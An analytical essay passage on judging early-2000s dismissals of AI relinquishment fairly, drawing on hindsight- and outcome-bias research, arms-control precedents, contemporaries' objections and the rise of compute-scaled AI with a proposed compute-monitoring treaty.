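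Recent replications leave some doubt about the size of the effect. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of d = 0.60, meaning the groups differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. They also replicated a 1977 experiment on judgments about the future with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. But in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and the effect was only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*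 lists another failed replication, from 2024.

The bias is probably real, since the larger study found a clear effect and the bias has appeared in many other settings, but its size probably varies with the people and the material. A grader should guard against it, but cannot correct for it by subtracting ten points from every estimate, or assume that a harsh verdict on the dismissals must result from bias.

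### Rating a decision by its result

Outcome bias is harder to demonstrate, because a bad result is often evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, dealt with this by giving participants everything the decision maker had known. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision and others on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating for the decision to operate was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

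The students rated decisions that succeeded 0.70 points better on this scale, averaged over seven pairs of medical cases. They saw both versions of each case, and many repeated an answer they remembered, which probably reduced the effect. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of them whether the outcome should have influenced their ratings. Seven said no, though all seven had given better ratings to the successes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that the bias appeared again in a preregistered replication with 692 participants, none of whom compared the two versions of a case.

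In another experiment, the students judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also considered what he had missed, rating the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Nobody can find out what a campaign to relinquish AI would have achieved if it had started in 2001. Graders will be inclined to rate the dismissals lower if they imagine the campaign succeeding and higher if they imagine it collapsing, though they have no evidence for either outcome.

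Baron and Hershey also found that people rewarded a slightly worse decision when it turned out well. They asked students to imagine another student choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had unknown proportions. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the equal one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when both draws were red, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them again and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

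In practice the two biases tend to operate together. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, presented 76 students with the case of a city that had built a drawbridge over a river. Debris could lodge under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator to watch for this would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee. The others, as jurors, heard almost the same evidence but were also told that the city had decided against an operator and a flood had occurred. Only 24% of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city responsible for not hiring one.

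The jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, consistent with hindsight bias. But among participants who reached the same decision, jurors and committee members gave nearly the same estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski could not rule out that people had decided about blame first and then picked a probability on the side of 10% that matched their decision. The two groups also differed in more than knowledge of the outcome, because a trial directs attention to blame. People who grade the dismissals resemble the jurors in this way too, because the question usually comes up as an accusation.

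Real courts have faced the same difficulty. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of hindsight research, discusses a 2012 case in which a court sentenced Italian scientists and a former official to six years in prison. The court held that they should have warned the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

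A fair grader need not ignore outcomes. Fischhoff and Beyth gave an example of proper learning from a result, in which someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, putting each ball back. The first four draws give two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the next draw seems to be 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise. If the person began by considering every mixture equally likely, it rises to four in seven, or about 57%. Some hindsight bias in the laboratory may be a by-product of such learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people who learned facts about some objects misremembered their earlier judgments of other objects in the same domain, but also got better at estimating new ones.

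The same reasoning can apply to the quality of a decision. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, argued that bad outcomes can be proper evidence of bad decision-making in court, and that courts handle such evidence haphazardly. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, made the related criticism, as Lipshitz summarised it, that other research had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a paper also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In its usual form, the fallacy goes from "bad decisions lead to bad results" and "the result was bad" to "the decision was bad".

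Lipshitz is right that this inference is invalid as a deduction, but the outcome can still be good evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 are careless, and 30% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones turn out to be wrong. Then 24 careful and 12 careless forecasters are wrong. Learning that a forecaster was wrong should therefore raise the probability that they were careless from a fifth to a third, although most of those who were wrong were careful.

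How much an outcome tells us about a decision depends on what else we know. In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey distinguished information that only the decision maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both have. An outcome can be evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew relevant things that the judge cannot see. If we know only that a space shuttle has exploded, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Outcomes also deserve weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead the people who evaluate them. But if the judge has the decision maker's evidence and reasons in full, the outcome is no further evidence of how good the decision was. We may still learn something about the world from it that helps with similar decisions in future.

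We have nearly all the reasons given for the dismissals. Yudkowsky's argument was public, and so was most of what he could have known about arms control and computers. A grader can check directly whether comparing a ban on AI with ending world hunger was a good argument, without inferring its quality from what happened in 2023. The institute's need for support might be a motive to mislead, but we can learn little from the later history about whether it had any effect. The same twenty-five years would have passed without a halt whether the forecaster had been more confident or more cautious.

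The case for judging someone's reasoning by outcomes is stronger when they have made many similar forecasts. If Yudkowsky had called twenty policies impossible and governments had carried out eight of them, that record would count against his judgment even if each argument looked sound. The record would also have to include the forecasts that came true, and consist of claims that events could test. Whether events since 2001 can test a claim about feasibility is a separate question from whether the claim was well reasoned.

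### Two opposite pulls on the grader

Most experiments on hindsight bias give participants a single outcome, but the dismissals of AI relinquishment have two. The idea's revival since 2023 inclines a grader to conclude that the writers of the 2000s should have known better, while the absence of a halt encourages the opposite conclusion, that they were right all along.

A grader can support either verdict from the same old documents, much as Fischhoff's students did with the British officers' caution. Joy, for instance, cited both the biological weapons convention and the Senate's rejection of a nuclear test treaty. A grader thinking of the idea's later revival will probably treat the convention as the important fact, while one thinking of the fact that no halt followed will probably choose the Senate vote. A reader in 2001 had both facts but could not use later events to judge which mattered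 more.

Fischhoff and Beyth's results suggest that the two pulls may not be equally strong. Outcomes the students thought had happened distorted the memories of about three-quarters of them, compared with 57% for outcomes they thought had not happened. The open letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME are events, while the absence of a treaty is a non-event and easy to overlook. By this reasoning, the dismissals are somewhat more likely to be blamed unfairly than credited unfairly. But this is only suggestive, because Nixon's trips were noted more for what failed to happen than for what did, which may have made the students unusually aware of non-events.

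The choice of which texts to judge is a product of hindsight. Few people would now read two pages on relinquishment from a long technical work of 2001 if AI had stayed weak, or if the author had not changed his mind. Suppose careful writers correctly give each of 200 events a 2% chance of happening. About four will happen anyway. If a critic collects only those four forecasts, they will look terrible, even though none of the writers made a mistake.

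The selection can also make a writer look better. An admirer of Yudkowsky might quote his early warnings that AI could be catastrophic and leave out his worry about nanotechnology. Hardly anyone now evaluates what More and Kurzweil wrote about self-replicating machines, because such machines have not arrived. Yet they used much of the same reasoning there as they did about AI, so if that reasoning was poor, it was poor about nanotechnology too.

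### Remedies, and a procedure for grading

Trying to be fair does not help much. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias and found that it did not help to urge people to try harder, make the task more personally relevant, pay for unbiased answers or warn people about the bias. Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment in a blog post called *Hindsight bias*, but knowing the research does not make him or his readers immune.

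Researchers have had limited success in reducing hindsight bias by making people consider how things might have gone differently. Roese and Vohs concluded that considering other causal explanations for the actual outcome can also help. Kamin and Rachlinski had a judge tell some of their jurors to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all, but this made no difference. Of these jurors, 56.0% held the city responsible, against 57.7% of those without the instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that in the successful experiments people had to give reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them, not just imagine them. They suggested a verdict form on which jurors would have to write the alternatives down. They also discussed a proposal to split trials, so that jurors would judge a precaution before hearing about the accident, but thought this would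 be very hard to do. No technique they knew of removed the bias completely.

These results suggest the following procedure for grading the dismissals:

1. Choose the texts by a rule that does not depend on later events, such as all published replies to Joy from 2000 and 2001, and grade what they say about nanotechnology as well as AI.
2. Write down each claim, with its scope and conditions, before discussing whether it came true.
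3. Collect the evidence that was available on the date of the text, including evidence against the verdict one expects to reach.
4. From the standpoint of that date, write out two or three plausible histories other than the real one, and give reasons for each that a reader could have found at the time.
5. Estimate how likely each history was, and leave some probability for histories that nobody would have thought of.
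6. Grade the reasoning, and then check whether the grade would change if one of the other histories had occurred.
7. Only then ask, as a separate question, which of the claims turned out to be true.

Here are three futures that someone in 2001 could have imagined. In the first, AI keeps receding, as More had said it seemed to, and researchers are still waiting for a breakthrough in 2026. Nobody has relinquished AI, because nobody has needed to, and Yudkowsky's argument is a curiosity.

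If a small team had found the right design and built a powerful AI on ordinary computers around 2010, roughly as the Singularity Institute expected of its own project, the dismissals of relinquishment would look prophetic. Governments would have learned of the AI afterwards, and a campaign for a ban that started in 2001 would barely have reached its first parliamentary hearing.

In the remaining history, an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory in 2006 and kills a great many people. Frightened governments set up inspections of the kind Joy had sketched, starting with biology and extending them over the next ten years to other technologies on his list, including intelligent machines. They use the conventions of 1972 and 1993 as precedents. In this history "impossible" looks foolish, and people quote it as an example of how little technologists understood about politics.

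Yudkowsky's two pages are the same in all of these histories and in the real one, so their reasoning should get the same grade in each. A grader who would praise the coordination claim after the breakthrough of 2010 but condemn it after the virus is grading the history rather than the argument. The estimates in step 5 provide another check, because a grader who thinks the real course of events was already 90% likely in 2001 should ask why so few people predicted it.

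The person who writes the alternatives for this exercise knows what happened and may make them unconvincing. It helps to take them from forecasts published at the time, or to ask someone who expects the opposite verdict to write them. That is also about as close as a grader can come to a split trial, since it is hard to find a competent reader who has not heard of the AI boom.

Some criticisms of the dismissals pass the check in step 6. A reader could have objected to the word "impossible" in 2001, and the objection would be equally fair in every one of these histories. The complaint that Yudkowsky should have known he would one day campaign for a halt himself makes sense only in the real history. Other complaints hold in some histories but not others. For example, he was arguably wrong to think that controls on very expensive computers would be of little use, but he would have been right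 in the history where a small team succeeds on ordinary machines, so a critic has to show that the evidence at the time was against him.

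## What could have been known at the time

To show that the evidence was against Yudkowsky, a critic has to establish what he knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, on the date he wrote. That excludes later events and facts that only insiders knew. In 2001, for example, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan was secretly selling Libya equipment for making bomb fuel. The sales bear on whether states can stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the public learned the extent of the trade only in early 2004, so a critic can't fairly blame someone writing in 2001 for overlooking it.

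Yudkowsky was answering Joy, so he knew Joy's examples. How much further research he should have done is a matter of judgment, and should depend on how important the claim is and how strongly he put it. Someone who calls a policy against possible extinction all but impossible ought to have spent at least a week in a library first. Yudkowsky was 21 and had no training in arms control, which is a reason to think kindly of him, but he could still have found the relevant information in books and newspapers that were open to anyone.

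What could have been known also depends on the exact dates. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* appeared in June 2001, a month before the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention and three months before the attacks of 11 September. The later chapter has two relevant dates, mid-2006 for the draft and 2008 for the book.

### Precedents for restraint in 2001

In his article, Joy cited the American renunciation of biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969, as a "shining example of relinquishment." The United States gave up a class of weapons without waiting for other countries to agree, but it already had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use. AI was unlikely to be as easy to give up. Joy himself noted that companies were developing the three technologies that worried him for profit,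 whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Joy did not mention this. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued, and Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, described it in a book in 1999. The biologist Matthew Meselson, whose 1999 talk Joy cited when he discussed the conventions, had led the team that traced the outbreak to the laboratory. A reader who followed up Joy's footnotes in 2001 could therefore have learned of the Soviet violations, which were the strongest argument against his best example of relinquishment.

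The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention within a few years, so the ban failed if a ban has to bind everyone. The world survived because a hidden stockpile of germs does no harm until someone uses it or lets it escape. Yudkowsky thought a single hidden AI could be far more dangerous. The Soviet case therefore supports his pessimism about compliance, but it doesn't show whether AI relinquishment would need perfect compliance.

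Efforts against nuclear proliferation had gone better than informed people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2001 there were eight, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. South Africa had built six bombs and then dismantled them. The weapons spread slowly even though the basic physics was in textbooks and many governments had a motive to use it. This was partly because bomb fuel is hard to make and, as Joy conceded, radioactivity is easy to measure. A ninth nuclear state would also be bad but survivable for the world. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that governments can slow a technology for decades, but not that they can stop it everywhere.

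The best example of researchers restraining themselves came from genetics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed this moratorium for about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. But only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and the scientists wanted to resume as soon as they safely could. The episode would have encouraged someone who wanted AI researchers to agree on safety rules, but it was weak evidence about whether a ban without an end date would work.

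The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bears more directly on Yudkowsky's claim that humanity lacks the unity to enforce a ban. Twenty-four countries signed it at first, and by 2001 more than 170 had joined. They had not become noticeably more united, but the treaty gave them financial reasons to cooperate. It required members to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. China and India joined only after richer countries promised money to help them switch to substitutes.

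The Montreal Protocol had advantages that a ban on AI would lack. Chemical companies could sell the substitutes, and one truckload of smuggled refrigerant does no measurable harm to the ozone layer. But people dismissing relinquishment in the 2000s could have known about the protocol, and it shows that world hunger was a poor comparison. Whether countries will cooperate on a problem depends much more on what they stand to gain or lose than on a general level of human solidarity.

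The facts about cloning in 2001 fit the contrast Yudkowsky had drawn between cloning and AI. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and within a year European governments were signing a treaty against human cloning. The treaty took effect in March 2001. This was easy for governments because human cloning was dangerous for the child, few people wanted it and it had no military advantage, whereas AI seemed likely to be useful to almost everyone. Still, the case shows that governments can act quickly against a technology before anyone has used it, if people find it disgusting and can do without it.

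A fair reconstruction also has to include failures of restraint. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, although it had joined the 1925 treaty that forbade their use. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and within a generation they were bombing cities from aeroplanes. A reader in 2001 could have found all of these cases in ordinary reference works, although scholars have since compiled much longer lists of restraint and its failures.

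The historical precedents did not include a case where everyone permanently gave up a technology that was both profitable and militarily useful. Yudkowsky therefore had decent support for thinking a permanent and unanimous halt would be unprecedented. He had much less support for treating coordination as hopeless in general, and almost none for using the word "impossible".

### What the next seven years added

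Most of the political news between 2001 and 2008 made a ban look harder. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, wrote in his chapter *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the administration wanted to protect the secrets of biotechnology companies and of American research on defences. He was wrong to add that the United States had withdrawn from the convention, since it rejected only the inspections. But the reasons he gave would apply at least as strongly to AI companies and military AI projects.

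North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, a few months after Yudkowsky circulated his draft. The exposure of Khan's network showed that a private supplier could help several states towards a bomb. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, which suggests that powerful states will sometimes use force to stop proliferation but may be badly mistaken about who is pursuing weapons. More encouragingly, Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and by 2008 nobody had produced evidence of a cloned baby, although the United Nations had managed only a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

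In 2005 the Harvard biologist George Church offered a more useful idea than another treaty text. He proposed fitting DNA synthesisers, machines that build genetic material to order, with electronic locators. Manufacturers would program the machines to refuse dangerous sequences, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Inspectors would track the machines, which are easier to find than ideas. Anyone writing about AI in 2008 could have asked whether something similar would work for the most powerful computers.

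Hughes described Church's proposal but did not apply it to computers. He wrote that in AI research the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant", and that monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information infrastructure. How much computing power AI would need was an open question at the time, but Hughes's remark shows that a supporter of strict international control could share Yudkowsky's assumption about hardware.

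### Objections from contemporaries

Objections published at the time are a useful test of what could have been known. Even people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about a great deal did not think relinquishment would work, which is awkward for his critics. Hughes wrote that moratoria "cannot and will not be implemented". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama considered it "extremely difficult to renounce science", in an interview that circulated on a mailing list as Molloy's *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment* (2001). Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a persistent critic of the Singularity Institute, called prohibiting AI "technically impossible and politically unlikely".

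This agreement is some defence of the dismissals, but a weaker one than the number of names suggests, because several of these people read one another's work and were reacting to the same article by Joy. Few of them had studied how governments negotiate treaties.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from the difficulty of a ban. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem of Friendly AI. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that ignoring politics was a fundamental error. He argued that rich companies and governments would buy or seize researchers' ideas and then choose the values of the resulting machines. Companies would choose profit, and governments political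 and military power. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and thought only a strong public movement could force such organisations to accept regulation in everyone's interest.

Hibbard disputed the cheap-hardware claim and then the wrong-hands claim. Critics had objected that regulation would hold back honest projects and let dishonest ones win. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message he sent to a mailing list later that month, Hibbard answered that dishonest projects would be held back too, because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled designers and network connections, while a government project for safe AI could have a budget on the scale of national defence. He was less confident about countries that refused to regulate. He called them "a disturbing problem" and hoped the number of dictatorships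 would keep falling.

The institute responded by asking Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one. The request was fair, because "regulate it" is as vague as "relinquish it" until someone specifies what an inspector would check. Someone also defended the institute's guidelines as applying to minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard replied that values can be derived only from other values. Neither the request nor this defense addressed his point about who would own the machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard complained that the institute's newer theory still discounted politics in the period before superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had taken part in the 2003 debate, and in June 2006 he and Hibbard argued about the draft of his chapter in an exchange headed *Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky therefore knew about Hibbard's objections, rather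 than merely being able to look them up.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the 2003 debate, thought much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would progress, since peer review and regulation could help only if progress was gradual. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and runaway progress. Yudkowsky's forecast of sharp jumps gave him a coherent reason to reject Hibbard's advice, but nobody could show in 2003 that the forecast was correct.

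In 2004, Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, suggested that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes to greater intelligence, such as studying human cognition and planning how to enhance it once the technology existed. He was disputing the comparative claim, not defending relinquishment. Dai quoted the suggestion many years later in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

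The institute had published an answer to part of this. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) explained that AI was easier to start work on than connecting brains to computers, that a small organisation could influence it more, and that it would probably arrive first. The institute would have supported several projects if it could have afforded them. It was also already doing a little of what Dai recommended by preparing a website on why Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not make AI safe, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*.

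The bulletin also contains the best evidence for Dai's view. The donations it lists for March and April 2004 come to about $9,000, and the institute was looking for donors to match a further $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. It had two confirmed members of a team that was supposed to build the world's first general AI. An organisation of that size could publish warnings and study alternatives. But its chance of building a working AI before every company and government was surely tiny, and people could have seen this in 2004 from the institute's own accounts. If the institute thought the stakes made even a tiny chance worth pursuing, it should have given a tiny chance of a successful ban the same consideration.

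Hughes, who had argued for regulation over relinquishment since 2001, wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and call on sanctions or, in the last resort, military force. His case against outright bans was weaker than his case for enforcement. He inferred from the history of arms control that governments would never completely prohibit a technology with beneficial uses. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for a narrow ban, since it prohibits weapons without prohibiting the rest of biology. A critic of relinquishment would therefore have to explain why AI could not be divided in a similar way.

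Hughes admitted that the agencies he proposed might sound as quixotic as abolishing the technologies, but he pointed out that seventeen years earlier most people had expected the Cold War to last well into the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky could have used the same example in 2001. The sudden end of the Soviet Union is a good reason to avoid calling a political change impossible, though it is no evidence that states would agree to a ban on AI.

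Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, came closer to Yudkowsky's position in *Our Final Century* (2003). Rees gave civilisation about even odds of surviving the century. He thought an international moratorium could slow particular lines of research even if it could not stop them completely. He argued that a 90% effective ban is far better than none when the objection to an experiment is ethical, but that enforcement must be nearly perfect when a single experiment could cause a catastrophe. Governments usually fall far short of that, he argued, as the trade in illegal drugs shows. His reasoning is much the same as the unanimity claim, though he had no stake in Friendly AI.

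In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the US appeals court judge Richard Posner proposed that governments weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent. He also suggested a board with the power to forbid exceptionally dangerous research. AI was a small part of his book, but his method would have been useful to those who dismissed relinquishment, because it requires estimating both how likely a policy is to succeed and how much it would be worth if it did.

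By 2008 these views were easy to find. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) contained Yudkowsky's chapter, a foreword by Rees, and chapters by Posner and Hughes. The editors also thanked Joy for discussions of the book's subject.

### Signals and noise

In these texts, Hibbard expected enormously expensive computers, Dai recommended publicity and Hughes proposed enforcement, while the institute carried on with its plan. This record looks more damning than it is, because most forecasts have had dissenters, and we can pick out the right one only because we know what happened next.

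The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which asks why the Japanese attack in December 1941 surprised the Americans even though their codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, which are clues to a particular enemy action, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them. She observed that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but not before. In the autumn of 1941, for example, the codebreakers intercepted a request from Tokyo for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. In retrospect, the request looks like preparation for a bombing raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, or to sabotage in Hawaii. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant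 information but far too much irrelevant information.

Someone who read widely about restraint in the 2000s faced the same difficulty. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. In *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, excerpts published by the Foresight Institute, he added that people cannot even tell whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge technologies in advance. If he was right, neither relinquishment nor Friendly AI was urgent. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) warned that the tunnel vision of technological prophets makes the future look unavoidable. They were criticizing Joy, whose fears they thought out of proportion, though the warning now sounds like a shrewd criticism of the dismissals.

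Even supporters of regulation disagreed about whether inspectors could find prohibited AI projects, which now seems the most important point. Hibbard expected rule-breakers to need large computers that would be hard to hide. Four years later, Hughes expected that there would be no facility for an inspector to visit. A reader who trusted whoever disagreed with Yudkowsky would still have had to choose between Hibbard and Hughes.

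Hibbard's own messages contain both predictions that look good now and ones that don't, and a reader in 2003 had no reliable way of telling which were which. Besides the expensive computers, he predicted that real machine intelligence was decades away, and he thought that regulating AI before a breakthrough would be counterproductive. Few people now credit him with foresight for his proposal to make AI safe by training it to value human happiness, which it would recognise in people's faces, voices and body language.

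Dissent is still useful if the grader judges its reasons rather than how well the prediction turned out. For example, Hibbard remarked that dishonest projects would be hindered by having to hide. That disadvantage belongs in any comparison between careful and careless builders, and Yudkowsky could have checked whether his argument allowed for it without knowing the future. The prediction of $5 billion computers is a rival forecast, so it counts against Yudkowsky only if the evidence of 2003 already favoured it.

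It also matters how common an objection was. If most people who had thought about AI in 2003 expected it to need enormous computers, Yudkowsky ignored a warning he should have taken seriously. If Hibbard was one of the very few who did, failing to single him out was a mistake most careful readers would have made.

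## Whether the scaling paradigm could have been foreseen

Hibbard expected that building an advanced AI would take $5 billion computers, while Yudkowsky thought a lone hacker could do it. So far Hibbard's forecast looks better. Companies have made AI more capable mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power, an approach researchers call the scaling paradigm, and the leading models are trained in enormous data centres. An obvious defence of Yudkowsky is that nobody could have known this in 2001. His claim that cheap hardware would be enough is a good test of that defence, because other people were publishing technical forecasts on the same subject at the time.

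### Why cheaper computers were supposed to be enough

In section 6.1.2 of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky treated computing power and skill as substitutes. A single chip in March 2001 performed about a billion operations a second, and he thought that building an AI on an ordinary Pentium III would take someone vastly smarter than he was. Faster machines would lower the skill required until "any good hacker may be able to do it". They would also help directed evolution, in which a computer generates and selects programs that nobody has to design.

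Part of this turned out to be right. Today's developers use computing power to produce abilities they could not have written by hand, and they often don't understand the result.

Yudkowsky was less clear about money. He listed how much differences in talent affect progress, compared with differences in funding, among the factors that would decide how dangerous cheap computing became, but left the answer open. If funding mattered far more than talent, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. That is close to the world of 2026, but he gave it one sentence and did not ask whether a project that needs far more money than its rivals is also easier for a government to find.

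### How training moved into large data centres

For more than a decade after 2001, events seemed to support the claim that a lone hacker could advance AI on cheap hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. He used two graphics cards made for video games and finished in less than a week. Someone judging the claim that year would probably have called it prescient.

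The largest training runs then grew far faster than chips improved. Researchers measure a run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. Krizhevsky's took about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, more than half a million times as much. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Computing power kept getting cheaper, as Yudkowsky had expected, but developers responded by buying far more of it.

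A reasonable round figure for a frontier training run in 2026 is 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year took less than that, and many took much less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), wrote that the largest ones may have taken more, and supposed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them.

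A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 25,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, for almost four months, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Buying them would cost nearly $800 million, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. The final run is only part of the total cost. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model is rewarded for good results).

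The supply of chips is more concentrated than their use. According to Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Nvidia designs many AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates key components, and the Dutch company ASML makes key machines for the factories. He estimated, speculatively, that about three factories produce all the logic dies, the parts that do the computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

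### What an inspector could look for

MIRI's proposed treaty depends on this concentration. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher said in his talk that an H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town.

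Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, since the treaty would let people keep using existing AI. Scher suggested limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training across several groups requires them to exchange large updates constantly, but answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on other machines and check that the results match. Research on these methods is at an early stage, and better techniques for training across distant sites could defeat the speed limits.

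Scher was confident that governments could find large data centres but unsure about small ones. Smuggling adds to the doubt. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the H100 price above, that would be nearly 100,000 chips, enough for several frontier runs at once. However, analysts could see this traffic in trade statistics, where a hacker's source code would not appear.

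The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let a smaller computer do the same work. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and that governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Scher called this one of the plan's weak points. The inspectors would face much the same problem as Joy's, because they would have to police knowledge without a physical site to inspect.

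### What the evidence of the 2000s supported

A forecaster in the 2000s could have foreseen that scale would matter without foreseeing that it would concentrate AI development in a few places, or that this concentration would give inspectors something to inspect. The evidence for these three predictions was very uneven.

The view that scale would matter was respectable well before 2001. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the power of a human brain before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In a 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to better machines. Kurzweil made similar forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Yudkowsky also held that more computing power would make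 AI easier to build, so he could hardly claim not to have known this, and defending him doesn't require that claim.

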